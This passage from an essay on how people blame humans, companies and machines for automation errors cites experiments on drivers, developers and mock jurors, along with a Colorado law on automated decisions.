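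Blame could instead stay with the people nearest the machine, even as they lose the ability to prevent its errors. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* points out that drivers have difficulty taking over at once when the automation fails, so it is unreasonable to expect them to stay vigilant. A worker who has to approve the plans of a robot that is right 98% of the time is in a similar position. An experiment could test this by giving the human in a story ten seconds, two seconds or half a second to intervene. If people blamed her about equally in all three versions, they would be assigning blame by her role rather than her control.

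The remaining possibility is that blame moves to companies. In Joo's 2022 data, programmers and companies together already received about 75% of the responsibility. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their story, people judged the developer a major cause of the losses, and judged it about equally whether it had ignored safety test results or never run the tests. One of the mock jurors assigned less fault to an AI for revealing confidential information because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

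The law may encourage the same shift. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions directs courts in certain discrimination cases to decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. But a legal rule can make a company pay without changing whom people blame, so verdicts alone would not confirm the shift. Support would come from studies in which people rate the blame of the machine, its user and its company separately. As the machine in the story became more capable, the company's blame would have to rise while the user's fell and the machine's stayed level or fell.
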